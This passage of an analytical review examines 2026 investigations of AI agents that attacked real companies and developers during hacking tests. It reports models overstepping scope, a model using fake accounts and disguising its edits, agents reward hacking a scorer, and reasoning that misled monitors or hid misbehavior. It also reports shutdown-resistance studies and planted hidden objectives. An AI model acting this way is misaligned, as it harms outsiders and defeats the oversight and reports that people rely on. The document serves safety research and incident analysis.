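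The private note is also ambiguous, because the model may have been keeping its concerns from its operators, as Anthropic suggests, or the offer of privacy may have led it to think there was something to confess. Even in private, 73% of the answers acknowledged no harm. Anthropic argues that when the model's answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of its beliefs. That assumes the model had a settled belief, but it may have produced a new estimate each time, influenced by the latest question. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

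The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens discussing whether the internet it had reached was real. It labeled 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece labeled 66% as real. When researchers suggested that the model had been biased, it agreed at least partly every time and fully in 60% of its answers. Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked about a key step in its own transcript. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, almost always recognized the bias when shown the same transcript.

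Claude Opus 4.7 did not rely on the idea that it was in a simulation. In 89% of its answers it said that it was attacking a real company, and in 75% it said that it had authorization. When researchers asked who had given the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover one. This is weak evidence that the model knew this during the attack, because the question strongly suggested the answer. The early version of Opus 4.6 behind the January break-in always claimed authorization and never said that its targets were most likely unrelated outsiders.

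Mythos 5's account also misled Anthropic's monitor for sabotage and recklessness, which flagged far more of the model's actions once researchers removed the reasoning. The monitor did better on Opus 4.7, which gave a less reassuring account and wrote openly that its target was real. Even with that reasoning included, the monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack.

### Do chains of thought give the real reasons?

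Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires, among other things, that each reasoning step affect the result. One way to check this is to replace a statement with its opposite. If the agent in the backup example deleted the folder just as readily after "the backups are current" as after "the backups may be old", the age of the backups was not the reason.

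In early experiments, researchers added a hint suggesting an answer to a question, looked for cases where the model switched to that answer, and checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Studies from 2023 onward found that models often used a hint and then gave some other justification. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment in which even models trained to reason at length acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time.

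Newer results are better for some models, provided the investigator can see the chain of thought. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints 99.3% of the time in its reasoning but only 79.9% of the time in its final answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 95.5% and 72.5%. These were the two most consistent models, and several others almost never mentioned the hint in their answers. An investigator who has only the final answers may miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its reasoning.

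A planted hint is an artificial case, because the researchers know in advance what to look for. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's model Gemma had to explain a short program that picks a random number using two values, named "max" and "min". Gemma stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the names caused most of the errors.

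Gemma did not write out its reasoning in that test. When Karvonen and colleagues applied the method to models that do, they found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought, and some cases where the chain of thought was unfaithful. An investigator of a real incident is in much the same position, because nobody planted the cause.

Unfaithful reasoning is less likely when the model needs the reasoning to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that point this way, along with newer work showing that a model may keep writing long after its answer is settled. This suggests that some parts of an agent's transcript deserve more trust than others. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register on PyPI and thought it needed a phone number to get one. It would have struggled to organize hundreds of actions around that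 problem without writing any of it down. But a false reason for believing that the internet was simulated served it just as well as an accurate one would have.

### When training teaches a model to write less

Training can make a chain of thought less informative. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the grader can read the chain of thought and marks down admissions of cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without admitting it. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally shown chains of thought to some of its graders.

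According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT means chain of thought), the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores. OpenAI's standard measure of how much a model's reasoning reveals also stayed fairly constant.

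Redwood Research mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely, but argued that the checks could miss a rare effect. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score each time. That would be about 15 attempts in every million overall. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, and the standard measure might not change. The reviewer guessed there was about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed such statements.

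Anthropic had made the same mistake on a larger scale, exposing the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An early version of Opus 4.6 carried out the January break-in, so the exposure may have affected what it wrote during the attack. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehavior look unintended. It adds that later models could partly inherit the problem if developers train them on the affected models' reasoning.

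### How much less Astra reveals

In March 2026 OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its new model, reported that the chain of thought revealed substantially less than before. To test this, a second model reads only Astra's chain of thought from a task and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced it.

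Most of the decrease came from Astra's chains of thought being shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the gap with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, disappeared, but it remained in two sets of tests. In those tests, the researchers changed something in the task and Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the change. This is worse for an investigator than an empty chain of thought, because an investigator can easily see when the reasoning is missing.

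In programming tasks that could be completed only by cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary reorganization of the code. OpenAI says this may not be deliberate but is consistent with more motivated reasoning. Anthropic found something similar in Mythos 5.

The UK's AISI tested Astra on mathematics problems without letting it write out any reasoning. Astra could solve problems rated at about 31 minutes half the time, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about how to word its chain of thought 93% of the time, up from 48%. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes hide misbehavior from monitors when told to, though apparently not when the misbehavior itself required long reasoning.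 OpenAI is still investigating why Astra can control its chain of thought so well, and is fairly confident that graders reading the reasoning are not the main cause.

Asking a model follow-up questions doesn't necessarily produce a true account. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated its false claims or failed to correct them.

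Outside investigators may see even less than the developer. Users normally get a summary of Astra's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing in AISI's long simulated hacking runs.

### Why investigators still rely on these statements

Despite its doubts about Mythos 5, Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about edited re-runs and measurements of a model's internals, whose results depend more on technical details. This argument is reasonable, but experience did not prevent the July mistake. The September analysis used the models' statements more cautiously by checking how they changed with the question, the timing and the expected reader.

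The statements also contain information that is hard to get elsewhere. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehavior far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. Monitorability has declined in OpenAI's Astra model, but Tomek Korbak, a member of the company's technical staff, called monitoring the chain of thought a core part of its safety strategy with "no good substitute now", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

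Sometimes the chain of thought is the only account available. METR relied on stored reasoning to establish that the agents' goal in the Hugging Face attack was to cheat the test's scoring. That reasoning is fairly convincing because it was incriminating and unprompted, and the agents then acted on it. Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation is less convincing because it was reassuring, and the model's actions would have looked the same whether or not it believed the claim.

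Developers may be able to train models to report on their own behavior more accurately. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their behavior, and the models improved even on kinds of cases not included in the training. Training them to explain their behavior in their own words gave weaker, mixed results. The researchers also point out that anyone who can ask a model whether a change to the prompt would affect its behavior could make the change and see what the model does.

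## Re-running the incident and examining the model's internals

Anthropic made changes of this kind to the transcripts of three of its incidents, restarted the models partway through and counted how often they still took the harmful action. This method, called resampling, doesn't depend on the model knowing its own reasons or reporting them honestly, which is its main advantage over questioning the model.

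Investigators can re-run an incident because a language model's only memory of a run is the text it receives. A copy given the first 66 actions of a transcript is in the same position as the original model was after those actions.

### How resampling works

In the backup example, a researcher could give 100 copies of the model the transcript up to the deletion, and another 100 the same transcript with an added line saying that no other copies of the files exist. Both groups need to be large because a model picks its words partly at random, so copies that read identical text may act differently. A second model, the grader, then counts how many copies in each group delete the folder.

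If 80 copies in the first group delete the folder but only 10 in the second do, the original agent probably deleted it because it assumed nobody needed the files.

Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet it was attacking was a simulation. If it was willing to attack because it believed this, it should attack less often when the evidence is edited to suggest a real internet, and more often when it is edited to suggest a simulation. If the model attacks equally often either way, the belief did not cause the attack. This test works only if the edits change what the model believes, so Anthropic also counted how often the model wrote that its target might be real.

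### Changing the evidence in front of Mythos 5

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from action 58, when the model was still exploring the systems it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package on PyPI. The researchers altered the result the model had just received, or inserted a new one, to include signs that the system was real or fake, such as genuine or fake security certificates. They then let the model continue for five turns, each a round of reasoning and action.

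At action 67, signs of a real system made Mythos 5 more likely to write that its target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs whether the evidence looked real, looked fake or was unedited. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs across the same three conditions. In one run, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

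By contrast, when the researchers made a blunter edit, adding one line that said the machine was live on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never tried to publish the package by its original route. In 22% of runs, however, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

So the model's belief did affect its behavior, but only when the evidence was conclusive. The 88% is the share of runs in which the model mentioned that the target might be real, even if it put the chance at only 5%. Mythos 5 may still have thought a simulation more likely and gone ahead despite the risk. Such recklessness fits the results better than an honest mistake, because a model that attacked only by mistake should have become more careful once it had doubts.

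Anthropic also suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. To test this, researchers inserted a user message at points near its harmful actions as a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, in 45% after two turns and in 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

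Part of the decline may come from the method. The turns after an earlier reminder apparently came from the original transcript, in which the model had carried on because it had received no reminder. The restarted model would therefore see a record of itself reading the instruction and ignoring it up to three times. If it had received the reminder during a live run, it would probably have stopped at once. This makes the 40% figure better evidence of how a model behaves after ignoring an instruction than of how quickly an instruction loses its effect.

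### A lucky stop and an attack that depended on permission

The internal research model ended its own attack when it recognized a real company's name, but it probably would not reliably stop whenever it knew it was doing harm. Anthropic restarted it from the point where it recognized the name and let it take up to ten more actions in each run. It stopped in only 5.5% of the runs.

If the model had a 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, however long it had already continued, it would have stopped within 200 actions about two-thirds of the time. But if each decision to continue makes the next one more likely, as the momentum effect suggests, it might never have stopped. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

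Evidence still affected this model's behavior. It never stopped when researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one. The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves. The model always stopped if they wrote that the situation was real, and never if they wrote that it was simulated. With a neutral opening it stopped 14% of the time, so some of the effect may come from the interference itself. The 100% result is also less impressive because the researchers had supplied the conclusion that the model had failed to reach.

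When researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. When they gave it the same option while it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of runs. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort eight times before and during its break-in, so a working way to quit might have prevented two of the four incidents.

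Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company, so more evidence of that should not have changed its behavior, and it didn't. Evidence about permission did:

| Text added to the transcript | Runs that only read pages or data | Runs that scanned, tried to bypass a login or changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% |
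| A banner on the company's system saying that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A note in the user's instructions prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

This is the clearest of the three results because the two kinds of evidence had such different effects. Opus 4.7 seems to have attacked because it assumed it was allowed to. Without prompting, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorization in its reasoning in only 1.5% of re-runs.

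### The UK institute's incident

After the UK's AISI reported its own incident in August, several experts discussed whether unclear instructions are the real fault if a clear prohibition stops a model. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations that went beyond the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

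In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the target is expected to install. On the code-sharing site GitHub, it submitted malicious code to a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and it created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

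XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some faulty instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off-limits, and that in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with this fault, the model tried to attack by the forbidden route. AISI had also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She argued that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind such incidents. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research took the behavior more seriously, because agents from several developers had repeatedly taken unauthorized routes when these looked useful. AISI's report gives some support to both views, since some instructions were faulty, but the agents also overstepped in some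 runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had tested an explanation like Mitchell's a year earlier. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, had found that some models working through math problems sabotaged a script that would shut down their computer, which looked like self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it was trying to finish the problems, which it took to be its main job. When they rewrote the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, stopped sabotaging the script. But Palisade reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several models sometimes sabotaged the script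 even after explicit instructions not to, and that the rate depended heavily on the wording.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-ran AISI's incident, making the situation steadily clearer to the model to test when it would stop. They took the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, compacted it into a summary, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. In separate runs, they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

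After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

An explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, so unclear instructions explain part of this behavior. They don't explain why the model went ahead after reading 16 signs that it was about to harm a stranger. The edited summary was odd, though, because it both described a plan of attack and forbade it, and Mythos 5 sometimes remarked on the contradiction. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a developer would normally put such a rule in the instructions rather than in a summary.

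The momentum effect could explain why this result differs from Anthropic's finding that a single line about the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. Anthropic put that line immediately before the decision and tested the model when it was only starting to commit to its plan. In the AISI case, the model had already been working on the attack for a long time, and the warnings were in a summary that it might have read dozens of turns earlier.

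Most other models had a similar gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

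The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models made about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 often noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. If a lack of ability had caused these errors, some should have supported the opposite conclusion and the weaker models should have made more of them, so this is good evidence of biased reasoning.

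### Simulating the whole event

A model restarted partway through an incident continues from everything the original model had already done, including any harm. To find out whether a model would get into the same trouble by itself, researchers have to build a new situation and run it from the beginning. Anthropic and AISI both did this with versions of Petri. In this tool, one AI model simulates the environment, including every website and person the tested model encounters, so nothing the tested model does reaches the real internet.

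Anthropic gave its models hacking tasks that they could solve only by leaving the stated scope. It counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 scenarios, each starting with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

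| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% |

Mythos 5 performed worst in both sets of tests. The rates mean little outside these tests, because Anthropic counted a wider range of actions and Anthropic's simulator tries to provoke bad behavior. The two sets of results are also less independent than they look, because the organizations used related tools and AISI's simulator ran on an Anthropic model.

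A model can have a low rate because it was unable to complete the attack rather than because it held back. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, such as being unable to create an email account. The newer Claude models mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's rate of zero might therefore rise if the attack were easier. Practical obstacles could also explain why two older models in Anthropic's test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, had lower rates (21% and 22%) than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

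The tendency also appears outside hacking. In simulated programming and data tasks that a model could complete only by probing the limits of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried to in 70%.

These simulations have a serious weakness as evidence about the real incidents. In every run where one of Anthropic's models did severe harm, it had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, and a model that attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation would never hurt anyone. However, Mythos 5 wrongly reached the same conclusion on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behavior in a simulation as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real.

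### Did newer models improve, or did they recognize the test?

Anthropic and AISI both found that newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized that they were being tested.

A model may attack more freely if it suspects its targets are fake, but it may hold back if it suspects researchers are checking whether it respects limits. In the second case, its good behavior is weak evidence of what it would do unobserved. Mythos 5 raised the second suspicion in only 2% of its runs in AISI's scenarios. The newer Claude models raised it far more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did so well.

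Anthropic's best evidence that training had an effect comes from a controlled comparison. Halfway through training Mythos 5, the company trained one version with exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model for accepting failure, and another version without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now thinks this was a mistake. Researchers later resumed training from the midpoint with a larger set of these exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, the resulting model averaged 2.8, down from 5.2 at the midpoint. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

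The two versions had the same history up to the midpoint, so the difference probably comes from the later training. But Anthropic measured the difference in simulated scenarios, and training exercises with impossible tasks might also teach a model to recognize tests that use such tasks.

Resampling avoids some of this problem because the text comes from a real incident and contains no simulated websites that could reveal the test. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and other models the Mythos 5 transcript up to action 67 and let each take one turn. Mythos 5 held back 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. The improvement was uneven, since Opus 5 almost never held back at the corresponding point in the research model's transcript. The figures also depend on what the grader counts. Mythos 5 went ahead in 77% of these one-turn runs but acted outside the test environment in only about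 45% of the earlier five-turn runs, which also started from action 67.

Together, these results make it likely that training accounts for some of the improvement, but they can't show how much. AISI is right to be cautious about the near-zero rates in its own simulations. It is giving METR its transcripts for an independent review.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each word. Researchers hope to use these to find what the model represents but doesn't write down. Anthropic mainly used two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns the activations at one point in the text into a descriptive paragraph. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come just before a particular word.

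Both tools gave some sign that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. In sentences where the model described its surroundings as simulated, the T-lens picked up words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model referred to a simulation, the autoencoder's description contained a signal that something was real.

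Anthropic calls this evidence weak, with good reason. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and even an accurate one may be ambiguous. At one point Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the autoencoder's description was that a real Stripe page had loaded. The description could reflect a hidden belief that the model was on the real internet, or just mean that the page looked and worked like Stripe's.

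The same difficulty affects the search for rationalization. In 2,430 answers, Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalizing for 103 of these answers (4%). Some described the model as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that allowed it to continue, so these descriptions may only summarize the text.

For the internal research model, Anthropic found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then continued anyway. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This is the right kind of comparison, but it may have been small, because only 15 answers in that set did not continue. Even if stopping made no difference, a rate of 10 in 210 would give a 48% chance of finding no signal in 15 answers.

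### Testing auditors on a goal they don't know

Nobody knows what Mythos 5 believed, so its case can't show how reliable these tools are. Researchers can test the tools on a model in which they have planted a secret. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the automatic graders used in training would reward, even when this made its answers worse for users. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams that did not know the goal then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine its internals and search its training data found the goal. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

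The experiment shows that investigators can sometimes uncover a goal that a model's answers do not reveal. It is weaker evidence that reading activations alone is enough, because the successful teams also had the training data, where the planted goal had left traces. Investigators of a real incident rarely get that much access, and METR did not in the Hugging Face case. Auditors in an exercise like this also have good reason to expect that something is hidden.

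### When investigators can't run the model or fool it

None of these experiments could be run on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Anthropic instead built a simplified simulation of the attack and tested its own models in it. The only way to get the flag was to break into a simulated Hugging Face, and other agents had left notes explaining how. None of the eight released Claude models broke in.

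Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to be more willing to reward hack (exploit flaws in how a task is scored). This version attacked in 38% of runs, with an uncertainty range of about 26% to 52%. The result shows that such training can make a model willing to carry out this kind of attack, but it can't establish that the same thing happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had a different history, and they had to discover information that Anthropic's simulation supplied in notes.

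Outside investigators may not have access to a model even when it still exists. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the company offers the model only by invitation. People without an invitation can read the transcript but can't restart the model from action 67.

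Some newer models may also recognize that a re-run is a simulation. In its own simulations in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). But in the later set of 100 scenarios, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their re-runs of the July incident because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

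## Telling an accident from sabotage

In the invented backup example, the emptied folder has five possible explanations: an accident caused by a faulty setup, an honest mistake by the model, recklessness, sabotage by the model, or sabotage by a person. The damage may look the same under all five, so investigators need evidence that is likely under one and unlikely under the rest.

| Explanation | Evidence to expect | Evidence against it |
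|---|---|---|
| Faulty setup | A wrong setting or instruction that dates from before the run, and similar trouble in other runs with the same fault | The setup worked as intended, or other models met the same fault and did no harm |
| Honest mistake by the model | A stated belief that fits what the model had seen, and a change of course when better evidence arrived | Errors that all favor carrying on |
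| Recklessness by the model | Warning signs that the model read before it took the harmful action | No warning signs, or a proper check that gave a reassuring answer |
| Sabotage by the model | Plans to damage or deceive, harm that the task did not require, and attempts to mislead people who could have stepped in | Easy chances to do damage that the model passed up, or an open report of what it had done |
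| Sabotage by a person | A change to code, data or instructions that investigators can trace to an account, and normal behavior once someone reverses it | The same behavior in an untouched copy of the system |

An investigator who finds a wrong setting knows why the harm was possible, but still has to find out why the model went ahead.

### Anthropic's four incidents

A configuration error contributed to all four incidents, and Anthropic calls it the "proximate cause". The models' own role differed from case to case.

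The setup contributed most to the January break-in, because the run would probably have ended harmlessly if the abort command had worked. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was still careless. It described its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and never checked whether it had permission to attack them. Three passages mentioned that the targets might be unrelated machines, but the model didn't follow up.

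The case for an honest mistake is strongest for the internal research model. It ran tests to check whether the internet was real and got mixed results. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage location was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. When researchers replayed this part of the run, the model concluded in 75% of replays that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion was not a fluke. However, it was biased toward interpreting the evidence in a way that let it carry on. When researchers showed it only clear signs that the internet was real, it left its current targets alone but always looked for others that might be simulated, which could eventually have led it to the same mistake.

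Claude Opus 4.7 is a clearer case of recklessness. When researchers asked what system it was attacking, it gave on average a 47% chance that a real company had agreed to take part, a 27% chance that the exercise's designers had built the system, and a 25% chance that the system belonged to an unrelated company. Most people would call someone reckless for deleting a user's account on a system they thought had a one-in-four chance of belonging to a stranger. But the model gave these figures only because researchers asked, and it may not have weighed the risk during the attack.

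Recklessness is also the best explanation for Claude Mythos 5's behavior. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and five times it noted that its next step would work whether or not it was (none of those steps was harmful in itself). Its training may partly excuse this. Many of its practice tasks used simulated websites, and in about 0.025% of training episodes it justified bad behavior by saying that its environment was simulated. In one, it decided to pay for a ticket with a coworker's credit card because it believed, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. It may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure, which would make its error on the real internet partly a habit. Anthropic doubts that training consistently rewarded such excuses, because they did not become more common as training went on.

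Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that a model had hidden its actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. This is evidence against sabotage, although Anthropic was assessing its own models. In a separate test by the UK institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Deliberately deceiving a person this way is much closer to sabotage, even though the model was still trying to solve the task.

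### What OpenAI's agents knew

OpenAI's setup also had serious faults. METR cites an estimate that 30–40% of the programs in ExploitGym can't be exploited in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks could reach one another through a shared server.

What the agents wrote is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake. They were instructed to use one specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used any other method. METR checked 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described their own or other agents' actions as unintended. It found no agent that thought the attack on Hugging Face was a legitimate part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but concluded "We should continue" after noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking.

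The agents knew they were breaking in, but they don't seem to have been trying to damage Hugging Face. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not check these counts carefully. One agent decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, although it kept using stolen credentials. Another vetoed a plan to use hijacked email access to contact the owner of a private dataset. Agents trying to cause damage would not have held back like this. But none of the agents alerted a person, and METR found only three to six that considered it.

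If sabotage includes deliberate deception, the agents were trying to sabotage their own test. Toward Hugging Face, they behaved more like burglars who want information, know they are trespassing, and give little weight to the harm.

The table doesn't cover the possibility that an agent takes another agent's assignment for an instruction. This may have happened on the message board, where agents received assignments from other agents. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they complied. Such an agent resembles one whose instructions a person has altered, except that no person was involved. Finding out whether this happened was outside METR's agreed scope.

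### Missing controls or misalignment?

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts say basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Ross McKerchar makes the case in detail in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos the day after Anthropic's July disclosure. Besides weak or missing passwords, Anthropic's models exploited an exposed debugging page and reused credentials. Closing those gaps stops an agent just as it stops a human intruder, so the defender doesn't need to know the intent behind an intrusion.

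Controls are easier to check than motives. An engineer can test whether a network connection is closed, but Anthropic's researchers spent weeks studying what Mythos 5 believed and still disagreed about some of the evidence. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

Researchers who blame misalignment can reply that models behaved differently in the same situation. When Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 usually went ahead and Opus 5 never did. A faulty network can't explain that difference. At OpenAI, isolation failed partly because the agents worked hard to defeat it. A company also can't isolate every useful agent, since an agent that handles email needs access to email.

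Some of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September involved no break-in. Fried and Sabin report that an unreleased model inserted instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore its developer's messages. Models also tried to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both sides can be right because the harm required both failures, so it makes little sense to argue over which one is the real cause. A closed network would have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, and so would models that stopped at the first sign that their target was a real company. Suppose, for illustration, that the enclosure has a gap in 1 of every 100 runs and that a model attacks through a gap 1 time in 10. That makes one incident per 1,000 runs, and halving either rate halves the incidents.

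The two numbers also affect each other if models look for gaps, as OpenAI's agents did. A more persistent model finds more gaps and is more likely to attack through them. Better alignment can therefore make the enclosure more secure.

Some controls also depend on recognizing bad behavior. Anthropic tested the automatic filter that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code, its programming tool, on the three incidents it disclosed in July. The filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise. In a few re-runs with the filter on, Mythos 5 often tried something similar after an action was blocked.

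Neither side denies the other's main point. McKerchar accepts that alignment has become a security concern and that a model's guardrails can add a layer of defense. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company's incidents came from both weak controls and models that had advanced faster than expected. They may still disagree about how much to rely on a model's good behavior. McKerchar was encouraged that the internal research model had stopped on its own. But it rarely stopped in Anthropic's later re-runs, so a security team probably shouldn't count on this.

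### The ByteDance intern

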